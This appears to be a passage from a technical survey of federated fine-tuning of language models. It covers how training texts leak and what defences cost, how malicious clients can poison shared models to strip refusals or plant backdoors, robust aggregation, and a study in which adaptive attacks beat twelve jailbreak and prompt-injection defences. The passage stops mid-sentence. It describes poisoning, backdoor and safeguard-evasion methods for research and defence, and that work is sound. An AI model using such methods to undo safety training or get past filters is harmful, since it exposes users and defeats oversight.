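Suppose an e-mail used in the latest training round announces a meeting on Friday. Before the round, the model gave "Monday" a 50% chance of being the next word and "Friday" 5%. Afterwards, "Monday" is still at 50%, but "Friday" has risen to 25%. Someone with only the newer model would usually get "Monday", but someone with both models can see the increase for "Friday". The stronger attack multiplies each word's new probability by a weight, which is larger for words whose probability rose more. With weights of 1 for "Monday" and 4 for "Friday", the products are 0.5 and 1.0, so "Friday" becomes the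 more likely choice.

Federated learning gives every client these successive models by design, while a company that trains a model centrally can keep its intermediate versions private. An outsider can still make a cruder comparison, between the finished model and the original, if the original is public. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison to detect training texts, and found that fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct next word in those texts even where the model still gives a wrong word a higher probability.

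It is unclear how much the stronger attack adds. Guo and colleagues report an average gain of about 10% on generation without input. For completion with the 8-billion-parameter model, they report 21.4% in the introduction and 13.4% in the results section, without defining either figure. Both could describe the same result if a score rose from 62.6 to 76.0, a gain of 13.4 points or 21.4%, but they don't give the scores needed to confirm this. The 13.4% figure is safer to quote because it accompanies the results for that task. The gain was small on Reddit comments, perhaps because they are short and varied and contain few names.

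### Defences and their cost in fit

Guo and colleagues tested four defences. One was a drift penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from the original model's. Another was to start from a safety-aligned model, already trained to refuse harmful or sensitive requests.

| Defence | Effect on leakage | Cost in fit |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | Low throughout for 1 and 3 billion weights; rises late for 8 billion and at once for 13 billion | The smaller models learn little from the data |
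| Clipping and noise (3 and 8 billion) | Clearly lower | Higher training loss; the weakest noise fits better but leaks more |
| Penalty on drift (3 billion) | Lower, especially with the stronger penalty | The model struggles to fit the data |
| Safety-aligned model (8 billion) | Lower, but still present, especially under the stronger attack | Not reported |

Guo and colleagues used training loss to measure how much the defences reduced the model's usefulness. Training loss is normally a poor guide to usefulness because memorisation lowers it too, but it is more informative here because each text is new to the model when the program computes its loss. The results still don't show whether the defences do more than slow down learning. The undefended 8-billion-parameter model also leaked less in its first ten rounds, so stopping training early gives some protection too. To be useful, a defence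 would have to make a model leak less than an undefended model that fits the data equally well, and Guo and colleagues did not make that comparison.

They also report noise multipliers between 0.01 and 0.8, but no privacy budget. If they clipped each e-mail's gradient separately and added noise in the standard way, the formula used for Gboard gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 7 for the strongest noise, 12 and 37 for the next two levels, and more than 5,000 for the weakest. These budgets would protect a single e-mail, not everything a person wrote. The experiment therefore shows that noise can reduce this kind of extraction, but it provides little evidence about how much a strong guarantee would reduce the model's performance.

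LoRA did better in studies of centralised fine-tuning. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA models highly resistant to extraction, even when looser matches counted as memorised. The membership study above detected 82.6% of training texts after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on news articles, but only 1.5% after LoRA. But GPT-2 is small, and in the federated tests LoRA protected the largest model least.

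### What the model remembered and what it could guess

An attacker who already has the first 80% of an e-mail has most of the information worth stealing. The opening usually names the sender and the subject, and the missing part may be a signature that appears in hundreds of the sender's other messages. Guo and colleagues also tested the attack with weaker starting points. It still worked with only the first 30% of the text, though less well. When they replaced about 40% of the words in the opening with synonyms but kept names, telephone numbers and addresses, the best scores fell well below 1.

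Many of Guo and colleagues' exact matches come from standardised messages, such as share-trading confirmations, an invitation to a holiday party and an announcement to all employees. The model's output for one access request scored 0.67 despite having the wrong date and requested resource, because the form's labels and the employee's address were right. Using each item once doesn't prevent repetition, since an announcement may be in dozens of mailboxes. Guo and colleagues do not mention removing such duplicates.

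The models may also have seen some of the e-mails before federated training. The Enron collection has been public for two decades and could well be part of Llama's pre-training data. Similarity rose sharply after fine-tuning, so the federated training clearly had an effect, but part of that effect may have come from teaching the model the format of Enron e-mails, which would help it reproduce what it had learned earlier. The paper says that the trained models leak more personal details than the original one, but its table of hand-counted details starts at round 3 and has no row for the original model.

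A good control would be to ask the fine-tuned model to complete Enron e-mails that no client used. If it did almost as well on those, most of its score on the clients' e-mails would come from templates and pre-training. The paper does not report such a test. It also does not include a model trained centrally on the same e-mails, so its results show that a federated model can leak but not whether federation increases or reduces leakage.

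### Federated and central training compared

Other researchers have compared federated models with centrally trained ones and disagree about the result. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights on data from three clients. They gave the model 30-token openings and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the endings of training texts. The detector counts exact copies, paraphrases and shared ideas.

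| Task | Matches, central training | Matches, federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.56% | 0.43% |
| Dialogue | 3.42% | 3.99% |
| Question answering | 2.15% | 2.92% |
| Classification | 0% | 0% |

Federation reduced matches on one task and increased them on two. The zeros for classification are not very informative because the answers were too short for the detector to count. When prompted with an opening from a client's question-answering data, the model trained with FedProx, which keeps clients' models closer to the global one, produced a match with that client's data 3.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for ordinary averaging. Model size had no clear effect, unlike in the Enron experiments.

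Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, reached a different conclusion with Chinese legal texts. They gave models the openings of training texts and counted how many edits would turn the output into the real continuation. Federated models reproduced less of the training text than centrally trained ones, but more than models without fine-tuning. This held for three averaging methods, whether the clients were similar or dissimilar.

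Udsa and colleagues note that a 2021 study also found less memorisation in federated models. They suspect this is because that study planted unusual phrases in the training data, whereas they looked for ordinary training text. That can't explain the legal-text result, because Hu and colleagues also used ordinary training text. Averaging may reduce exact recall without reducing looser resemblance, which the plagiarism detector also counts. The number of rounds also differed, with three in one study and ten in the other. On present evidence, a federation should not rely on averaging to protect its texts, even if it sometimes helps.

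### Searching for other clients' personal details

The main experiment by Hu and colleagues drops the generous assumption that the attacker knows how the victim's text begins. Five clients fine-tuned models with LoRA on legal documents. One client, the attacker, collected the passages just before names, addresses and other personal details in its own documents, and prompted the global model with these passages. The researchers then counted how many of the 8,870 personal details found only in another client's data appeared in the output.

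The attack found between 20% and 31% of about 71,000 passages, depending on the model, when each passage was used 15 times. With about three million passages, it found up to 56.6%. For comparison, Hu and colleagues also ran the attack on the original models, before any federated training on the clients' data. The totals below are calculated from the overlaps they report.

| Model and passages | Found with the federated model | Found with the original model | Found with both |
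|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2, 7 billion weights | 2,568 | 2,566 | 2,161 |
| Qwen1, 8 billion weights | 2,483 | 2,319 | 1,801 |
| Qwen1, larger set of passages | 5,165 | 4,919 | 4,611 |

The original Baichuan2 model produced almost as many details as the federated one. Hu and colleagues cite the 407 details that only the federated model produced as evidence of memorisation during fine-tuning. But the original model produced 405 that the federated one did not, and two random samples from the same model would also differ. For Qwen1, the federated model produced 164 to 246 more details than the original, which suggests that it did memorise something, though far less than a reader would infer from the headline figures.

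Most of the successes must therefore come from pre-training or guessing. The legal documents were public, and the attack mainly found addresses, birthdays and names, some of which a model could produce by chance in a million attempts. This would also explain why replacing the labelled personal details with asterisks before training only reduced the number found from 2,034 to 2,017. Hu and colleagues attribute this to pre-training and to details they had failed to label.

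They offer further evidence from OLMo 2 and Llama 2, which they say had no Chinese legal documents in their pre-training data. After one round of federated training, the attack found 23% and 26% of the details. They do not report results for these two models before training, so guessing could explain these figures.

A real attacker would also have trouble recognising correct details, because they would not have the list of true details that the researchers could check the output against. The smaller attack on Qwen1 produced one correct new detail for about every 520 outputs, and the larger attack produced one for about every 9,000.

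### Membership inference

Membership inference requires less of an attacker than extraction does. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report nearly 100% accuracy in most tests, on four models with up to 14 billion weights.

The attacker is a curious server that sees each client's gradient separately. It applies DAGER's geometric test to the model's internal vector for the whole candidate text instead of to single words.

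Deng and colleagues explain why older membership attacks do poorly on federated language models. Some train imitation models, which takes a lot of compute for models this large. Others track a text's influence over many rounds, but a pre-trained model adapts so quickly that there is little to track. A third group relies on different texts producing nearly unrelated gradients, but the gradients of language models are strongly correlated. The new attack needs only one round and no imitation models.

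It does need the gradient of one client's batch, however. Secure aggregation would hide that gradient from the server, and the attack does not show what a client or an outsider could learn from the global model alone. Deng and colleagues also say that it remains effective under strong differential privacy. For a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ with negligible $\delta$ limits every attacker to

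$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\approx 73\%$$

accuracy. If an attack does better than this against noisy gradients, the noise did not provide that guarantee for the texts tested.

### Whether keeping data local satisfies regulators

European data protection law applies to personal data, so it matters legally whether a trained model still contains any. In *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) warn against assuming that the updates or the resulting model are anonymous. Whoever is responsible for the data has to assess both, case by case. The paper is a factual description of the technology, not an EDPS policy position.

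The EDPS and AEPD still see advantages in federated learning because organisations transfer less data and keep better control over who uses it, and a single breach is unlikely to expose the whole training set. Both authorities expect reconstructing training data from model updates to be difficult and often impossible. But they note that extraction and membership attacks on finished models exist, and that a decentralised system has to comply with data protection law like any other.

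The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit published similar advice in 2024, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning*. The unit tells organisations to consider an attacker who observes how the model changes over time, as the client in the Enron experiments does. It also tells them to combine federated learning with other privacy techniques if they find that the shared information could expose people.

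Most of the techniques that EDPS and AEPD list, such as encryption and secure aggregation, protect data only until the model is finished. Differential privacy is the only one they list that also limits what the finished model can reveal to the clients who receive it.

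## Malicious clients in federated fine-tuning

A client can also attack the shared model by training on bad examples and sending the server the resulting update. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, found that a few such clients can weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests. The usual defence is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average of the updates with a calculation that a few extreme values cannot shift far. Robust aggregation did little against this attack, and it requires the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

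### Three harmful clients out of ten

Ten simulated clients, each with 500 examples, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Seven trained on ordinary conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections of people's chats with language models. The other three were attackers and trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They either took these examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset in which people have marked unsafe answers, or had another language model write them. Getting examples either way takes little skill or money. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random and averaged their LoRA updates.

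Ye and colleagues then gave the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They measured safety with a check for set phrases in the answers and with MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The share of answers that passed the phrase check fell by 33 to 48 percentage points, depending on the data, and the share that MD-Judge rated safe fell by 31 to 55 points. The 70% reduction reported in the abstract makes sense only relative to the starting score. Helpfulness on ordinary questions hardly changed, so an operator who tested only helpfulness would probably not notice the attack.

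Fewer attackers also did a lot of damage. In the test with WildChat and BeaverTails, one malicious client in ten reduced the phrase-check score from 79% to 55%, and two reduced it to 36%. With three or four, the score stayed between 34% and 39%.

The researchers started from a version of Llama 2 without safety training, so the model had to learn its refusals from the honest clients' conversations. The attack may have worked mainly by interfering with that learning. But safety training beforehand does not reliably prevent attacks. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang (2026) attacked three models that already had it. A single participant planted a backdoor that worked in 80% of attempts, with a detection rate of 7% and no loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

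Every client in such a federation receives the model's weights, so it could remove the refusals from its own copy without attacking anyone. A client that poisons the shared model also weakens the copies that other clients use, for example in a hospital's chatbot for patients.

### Three replacements for the average

If five clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20 for the same weight, the average is −3.2, so one client has reversed the direction of the combined update.

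To take the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values for each weight and keeps the middle one. Here the sorted values are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. To take the trimmed mean, the server removes a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Removing one from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of about 0.97.

A third method, Krum, compares whole updates. The operator first decides how many malicious clients, $f$, to allow for. The server then gives each of the $n$ updates a score,

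$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $u_i$, and keeps the update with the lowest score. With five clients and $f=1$, the sum covers the two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores $0^2+0.1^2=0.01$, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −20 scores about 878. The server therefore keeps 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates.

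These methods work only if a small enough share of clients are malicious. For the median, that share must be less than half. The trimmed mean can fail if there are more malicious clients than values removed from each end. Krum's guarantee requires at least $2f+3$ clients when $f$ are malicious, so five for one malicious client and nine for three.

Robust aggregation also relies on honest updates being similar. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe-FedLLM* that this does not hold for LoRA fine-tuning of language models, where updates have many dimensions and depend on the behaviour each client is teaching the model.

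### Honest outliers and ordinary-looking poison

If the −20 in the example is replaced with 5.0 from an honest clinic that treats a rare disease, the average becomes 1.8, but the median is still 1.0 and Krum still keeps an update of 1.0. The clinic's contribution disappears just as the attacker's did, because the server cannot tell from the number why it is different.

If every client has its own speciality, the coordinate-wise median can discard every client's contribution. For example, three clients might send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for three weights. The average keeps a third of each contribution, but the median for each weight is 0, so the weights don't change.

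This is one reason why robust aggregation can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) built *FedSecurity*, a software benchmark that includes the three methods above and many others. They concluded that nearly all existing defences are impractical, because real attacks are infrequent and the defences reduce accuracy when there is no attack. They recommend switching a defence on only after detecting an attack, which requires a detector that does not mistake unusual clients for malicious ones.

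The benchmark's cruder attacks are easy to recognise. A client may send zeros, random numbers or its update with the sign reversed. If the correct update from Anna's phone would raise a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, the reversed update lowers it to 0.20.

A more careful attacker can keep its updates within the normal range. Suppose three honest clients send updates of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for one weight, and two attackers both send −0.1. No value stands out, but the median is −0.1 instead of 0. If this happens in every round, the weight moves by −10 over 100 rounds. Honest clients' training will pull the weight back if the change makes the model worse on their data, but not if it only affects behaviour that their data doesn't cover, such as the response to a secret trigger.

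Ye and colleagues give another reason harmful examples can look ordinary. A client that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests trains it to give direct, detailed answers, as honest clients do with harmless requests. They contrast this with older attacks on image classifiers, where a client that labels cats as dogs trains the model in the opposite direction from everyone else.

### How the standard defences fared

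Ye and colleagues tested the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and three methods that remove suspicious clients or give them less weight. The table shows how often MD-Judge rated answers to harmful requests as safe. The last column gives the results of fine-tuning the model again after federated training.

| Honest clients' data, attackers' data | No attack | Attack, plain average | Attack, best of six defences | Attack, then repair |
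|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 66% | 26% | 28% | 84% |
| LMSYS-Chat, generated | 66% | 11% | 17% | 83% |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 43% | 12% | 14% | 82% |
| WildChat, generated | 43% | 6% | 10% | 73% |

The standard defences did somewhat better on the phrase check, where the largest gain in the main experiments was 15 points. The abstract understates their greatest improvement as 4%. With two malicious clients instead of three, one defence raised the phrase-check score by 21 points, from 36% to 57%, still far below the 79% that the federation scored without attackers.

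The experiment was a hard test for these methods because the server used only three updates per round. When it picks three clients at random from seven honest and three malicious ones, the chance of getting at least two malicious ones is

$$\frac{3\times 7+1}{120}\approx 18\%.$$

The attackers were a majority in about one round in six, so the median could not be expected to work in those rounds. Krum's guarantee does not cover even one attacker among three clients. The results do not show how well these methods would work if the server used many more updates per round.

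Sampling is probably not the whole explanation, however. In a separate experiment with four malicious clients out of ten, Ye and colleagues compared the directions of the clients' updates and found that honest and malicious updates did not form separate groups. Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

Tao and colleagues repeated the attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tested seven robust methods against it. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the attack reduced the MD-Judge score from 76% to 15%, and the best of the seven methods raised it only to 21%. With WildChat and BeaverTails, none of them raised the score.

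### Training a detector on LoRA updates

Tao and colleagues found that a server can recognise malicious updates using a classifier trained, before the federation starts, on examples of honest and malicious LoRA updates. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer and converts that sum into a probability that the update is malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight, and skips a round if nearly all the clients look suspicious.

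In the two BeaverTails tests, this raised the MD-Judge score to between 66% and 77% with LMSYS-Chat and between 51% and 55% with WildChat, close to the scores without an attack. A classifier trained on labelled examples can distinguish honest from malicious updates by relying on the few differences that matter, even though the updates do not form separate groups when their overall directions are compared, since that comparison counts every weight.

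The server needs suitable examples in advance, so an attack that leaves a different pattern might escape detection. Two of the defence's three versions also stop updating clients' weights after the first rounds, because the classifier becomes less reliable as the shared model changes. A client could behave honestly until its weight is fixed and attack afterwards.

In the third version, which scored highest on LMSYS-Chat, each client trains a second set of LoRA matrices that the server uses only for detection. This may work if an honest client has unknowingly collected poisoned data. But a deliberate attacker could train the second set on harmless examples and the real one on harmful examples, unless something forces it to use the same data for both.

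### Repairing the finished model

Ye and colleagues propose repairing the combined model after the last round, without trying to identify attackers. The server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model, or the damaged model itself.

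The repaired scores in the table come from the version in which another model wrote the examples. An existing dataset worked much less well, raising the MD-Judge score only from 12% to 18% in one test and from 6% to 13% in the other, with WildChat as the honest data. Examples written by the damaged model led to scores between 58% and 73%, so a federation without access to a suitable outside model can still recover much of the lost safety.

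The repaired model often did better than the unattacked model, but this does not mean that the repair completely undid the attack. When Ye and colleagues applied the repair to an unattacked WildChat model, the MD-Judge score rose from 43% to 75%. Much of the benefit comes from ordinary safety training that the original model lacked. An operator could include the repair in every training run without first deciding whether an attack has happened.

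The repair can make a model somewhat less helpful. The undamaged WildChat model's score on ordinary questions fell from 4.75 to 4.24 out of 10. Helpfulness did not clearly fall with LMSYS-Chat, and in a test that included programming data, the repaired model solved about as many coding problems as a model that had not been attacked.

When a language model wrote the attack data, the test was easier because the attack and the repair used the same generated harmful requests, with opposite answers. This overlap does not explain the repair's success in general, because the repair worked at least as well against BeaverTails, which came from a different source.

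A backdoor would be harder to repair, because training on examples without its trigger does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) presents a possible remedy. The defender adds backdoors with known triggers, which brings the model's internal representations of known and unknown backdoors closer together. The defender then fine-tunes the model to respond normally. This reduced the average attack success rate to 4.4% and changed ordinary performance by no more than 0.5%.

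### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They used training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, and saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

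Recruiting more honest clients may therefore not dilute a backdoor enough to stop it. If each client takes one training step per round and the server weights each client's update by how much data it used, the average gradient is the same as in central training on all the data. Adding an honest client then has the same effect as adding its documents to a central dataset, and adding clean documents did little to stop the attack in the study.

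The study did not test federated training, however, so 250 is not a threshold for any particular federation. The server may use a client in only a few rounds, limit the length of its update or combine updates differently. Clients also usually take many steps between rounds. The result also does not apply to every kind of poisoning. In Tao and colleagues' experiments with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the MD-Judge score depended on the share of malicious clients. It fell from 76% to 21% with two in ten, and to 8% with five.

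A deliberate attacker can easily write 250 documents, so the small number matters more for honest clients that collect text from outsiders. For example, someone could use an online form to plant 250 poisoned messages in a hospital's archive of 100,000 (0.25%), and the hospital would unknowingly train on them. Vetting the federation's members would not prevent this, and the resulting update might look normal because it comes mostly from genuine messages.

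Differential privacy gives a limit that does depend on the number of poisoned contributions. If the guarantee covers everything one client contributes, then removing $k$ malicious clients can change the probability of a successful backdoor only by a limited factor. Ignoring the small allowance $\delta$,

$$\Pr[\text{success with the clients}]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{success without them}].$$

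With $\varepsilon=1$ per client and a 1% chance of a behaviour arising without an attack, one malicious client can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With five malicious clients, the limit is 148 times the original chance, which has no practical value. A guarantee for single documents is weaker still, since at $\varepsilon=2$ per document, 250 poisoned documents give a factor of $e^{500}$.

### Inspecting updates that the server cannot see

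Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation because it hides the individual updates that robust methods use. In the example with five clients, the server sees only the sum, −16, which could come from one attacker or from five honest clients whose updates average −3.2. The server cannot compute a median or a Krum score from this sum. It also cannot clip individual updates, so it has to rely on clients to clip their own, and a malicious client can skip that step and send −20.

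Repairing the model after training avoids the conflict because the server needs only the combined result, but the operator has to know what kind of damage to look for. Range proofs, trusted hardware or group-wise sums can limit bad updates during training.

With range proofs, each client encrypts its update and attaches a cryptographic proof that the numbers in it lie within a permitted range. The server can check the proof without learning the numbers. If the range is −2 to 2, the attacker in the example can send −2 at worst, and the average is 0.4 instead of −3.2. The proofs require extra computation and communication, which grow with the count of numbers in the update, so a LoRA update of 4.2 million numbers would need much less of both than a full update of 7 billion. But the proofs limit only how large the numbers can be, so a harmful update within the permitted range would pass.

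Trusted hardware can decrypt the updates in isolation, compare them and release only the result. This allows any of the methods above, but clients have to trust the chip maker, and the program needs more memory and computation than a sum. For 6,500 clients with LoRA updates of 8.4 megabytes, a sum requires storing little more than one running total. Krum requires storing all the updates, about 55 gigabytes, and comparing about 21 million pairs.

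Krum also creates a privacy problem that hardware does not solve, because its result is one client's complete update. Anyone with the global models from before and after the round can subtract one from the other to obtain that update, then try gradient inversion on it. The program would have to average several updates or add noise before releasing the result.

In Google's newer keyboard system, an isolated program has access to the training text. A program of this kind could screen out poisoned examples before computing any updates. However, engineers could not read the rejected text to check for mistakes, and they would have to publish any change to the screening program in the public log.

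With group-wise sums, the server divides the clients into small groups, uses secure aggregation within each group and takes the median of the group averages. If 100 clients are split into 20 groups of five, three attackers can corrupt at most three groups, so at least 17 of the 20 averages used for the median are honest. However, each client's update is hidden among five instead of 100, and four attackers in the same group could work out the fifth client's update.

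Larger groups improve privacy but make the system less robust. If a share $p$ of clients is malicious and the server assigns groups at random, a group of size $g$ is free of attackers with probability of about $(1-p)^g$. More than half of the groups must be clean for the median to be reliable:

$$(1-p)^g>\tfrac12.$$

With groups of five, this method allows up to 13% malicious clients, and with groups of ten, less than 7%. A median of individual updates would allow almost 50%. With 30% malicious clients, as in the main experiments by Ye and colleagues, only about 17% of groups of five would contain no malicious clients. The three national laboratories could not use this method, since dividing them into groups would expose at least one laboratory's update.

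Another approach is to add noise to each update before the server sees it and then use a robust average. In *Robust and Private Federated Learning on LLMs*, Guerraoui and Gupta (2024) describe this as a promising line of research but leave open whether it will work for language models. The noise makes attackers harder to find. If each client in the example adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, the honest updates spread out so far that an update of −20 may no longer look unusual.

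The conflict would largely disappear if clients could remove private information from their updates before sending them. Wei (2026) claims to do this in *TriShield*, but the defence is designed to counter malicious servers and does not detect malicious clients. It targets NeuroImprint, an attack in which the server modifies a model so that individual parts of a client's update store individual training texts. Wei reports that the attack reconstructs 59% to 79% of clients' training data.

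A client using TriShield first resets parts of the model that show signs of tampering. It then runs its optimiser on public text for a few steps, without changing the model, so that the server cannot easily reverse the optimiser's calculations. After training on its private text, the client compares its update with gradients computed from 32 public texts and keeps only the part that lies in the gradients' main directions. In tests on GPT-2 with 8 to 1,024 private texts, this reduced token recovery from 100% to zero.

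Wei also claims to prove that the update contains no information about any individual text. The proof assumes that the gradients of the tampered parts are exactly perpendicular to the directions the client keeps. It does not cover the rest of the update, which the client still computes from private text and which other attacks might exploit.

The claim of "zero utility loss" has even less support. The client keeps only about 12% of its gradient, and Wei measured the effect on accuracy with 15 examples. The model classified eight correctly without the defence and seven with it, both close to guessing. The reported losses of less than 0.3% on full datasets are projections, so it is unknown whether a model can learn enough from updates filtered this way.

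## Twelve defences against prompt attacks tested by adaptive attackers

Attackers can use jailbreaks and prompt injections without taking part in training. Researchers have proposed many defences against them, and most looked nearly perfect in their inventors' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences and got past all of them, with success rates of 90% or more against most. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

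The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general attack programs with small computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account and improve after each failure. Researchers learned to insist on such tests during a decade of work on image classifiers, when simple attacks repeatedly broke published defences. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they moved on to language models.

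### Four kinds of defence

Prompting defences add text to what the model reads without changing its weights. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted document, so the model reads it last. This helps if the document only distracts the model, but does little against an injected instruction that is presented as a necessary step in the user's task. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and RPO uses optimisation to find text that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

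Three of the twelve are training defences, which change the model itself. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign target prompt injection.

Filters are separate classifiers that read the model's input or output and block anything that looks like an attack. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small BERT-type models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google does not publish the details of the fourth filter, Model Armor. Filters have to judge text with little context. A note asking an assistant to send a confirmation e-mail may be an attack or a routine office request, and a filter strict enough to stop the attack will often block the routine request too.

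Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the results of the first run's tool calls. Summarising doesn't require sending an e-mail, so if the agent sends the same e-mail in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from the documents, and MELON flags it. If an injected instruction applies only to the user's real task, the agent doesn't follow it in the second run, and MELON doesn't flag it. On the Llama 3.3 model, an attack program given no information about MELON found enough such instructions by chance to succeed in 76% of cases. With a description of MELON, it succeeded in 95%. Data Sentinel, the other defence of this kind, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document, and treats the document as hostile if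 the model doesn't repeat the key.

### The attackers and their budgets

| Attacker | How it improves its attacks | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace | 500 steps of 512 candidates each, for about 20 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a language model to write attacks that score well | 32 sessions of five attempts per target |
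| Search | Has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Human | Participants in an online competition revise their own attempts | More than 500 people, $20,000 in prizes |

Nasr and colleagues used the gradient-based attack only against RPO, because they consider such methods unreliable for text. For each of the other defences, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

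Human attackers did best. In 29 scenarios that both competition participants and the search program attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

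### Success rates before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues say that most of the twelve defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The table's figures for fixed or weak attacks come mostly from Nasr and colleagues' own tests, and some are higher. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, transcribed most of these figures from the paper's main chart.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed or weak attack | Adaptive automated attack |
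|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% (0% in the chart) | 90% |
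| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Seven rows come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. Other rows come from tests of whether the model prints a target phrase or answers a harmful request.

A fixed attack can reveal little about how well a defence works. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so its success rate would also have been 0% with any defence added. The search program succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. This rate fell to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, but was 81% with Protect AI's detector.

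PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also blocked many ordinary tasks. Gemini completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector, because the filters blocked so much harmless text. Prompting defences barely affected Gemini's ordinary use but gave almost no protection.

The study left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text cannot change an existing plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, but they show that the negative results do not extend to every design.

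### Training on attack texts and internal changes

The most direct form of adversarial training for language models uses the min-max objective from image classification, but replaces altered pixels with attack texts and treats a refusal as the correct answer.

The difficulty is that the search is slow. GCG, the standard gradient-based attack, evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates to find one 20-token text. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) puts the time at more than 30 minutes per text, so finding 10,000 training examples would take over 5,000 hours of computing. The examples would also go out of date, because the attacks that work best change as the model learns.

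Developers therefore usually prepare a fixed set of attacks before training. Training then takes little compute, but it no longer searches for new attacks, which is what made adversarial training effective. Nasr and colleagues note that, on image models, training against a fixed set of changes failed as soon as attackers adapted. Only training that searched for new attacks at every step gave real robustness, and only against the type of change it searched for.

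A cheaper search leaves the text alone and changes the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. If $h(x)$ stands for these internal numbers on a harmful request $x$, and $y$ is a refusal, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r} L_\theta\big(h(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\right]+\lambda\,L_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The limit $r$ sets how far the program may change the numbers. Ten small steps usually replace GCG's 256,000 candidates, so the extra computation is about the same as for images. The last term trains the model to give helpful answers to ordinary requests. Without it, the model could satisfy the objective by refusing everything, and if the term's weight $\lambda$ is low, the model still refuses too often.

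The method assumes that a successful jailbreak moves the internal numbers by less than $r$. Completely rewriting a request, or spreading it over several messages, may move them much further. None of the twelve defences used this kind of training, so the study does not test it directly.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers try to stop the model from producing harmful content whatever the prompt looks like. Training compares the model's internal state $h_\theta$ with the state $h_0$ of a frozen copy of the original. A simplified version of the objective is

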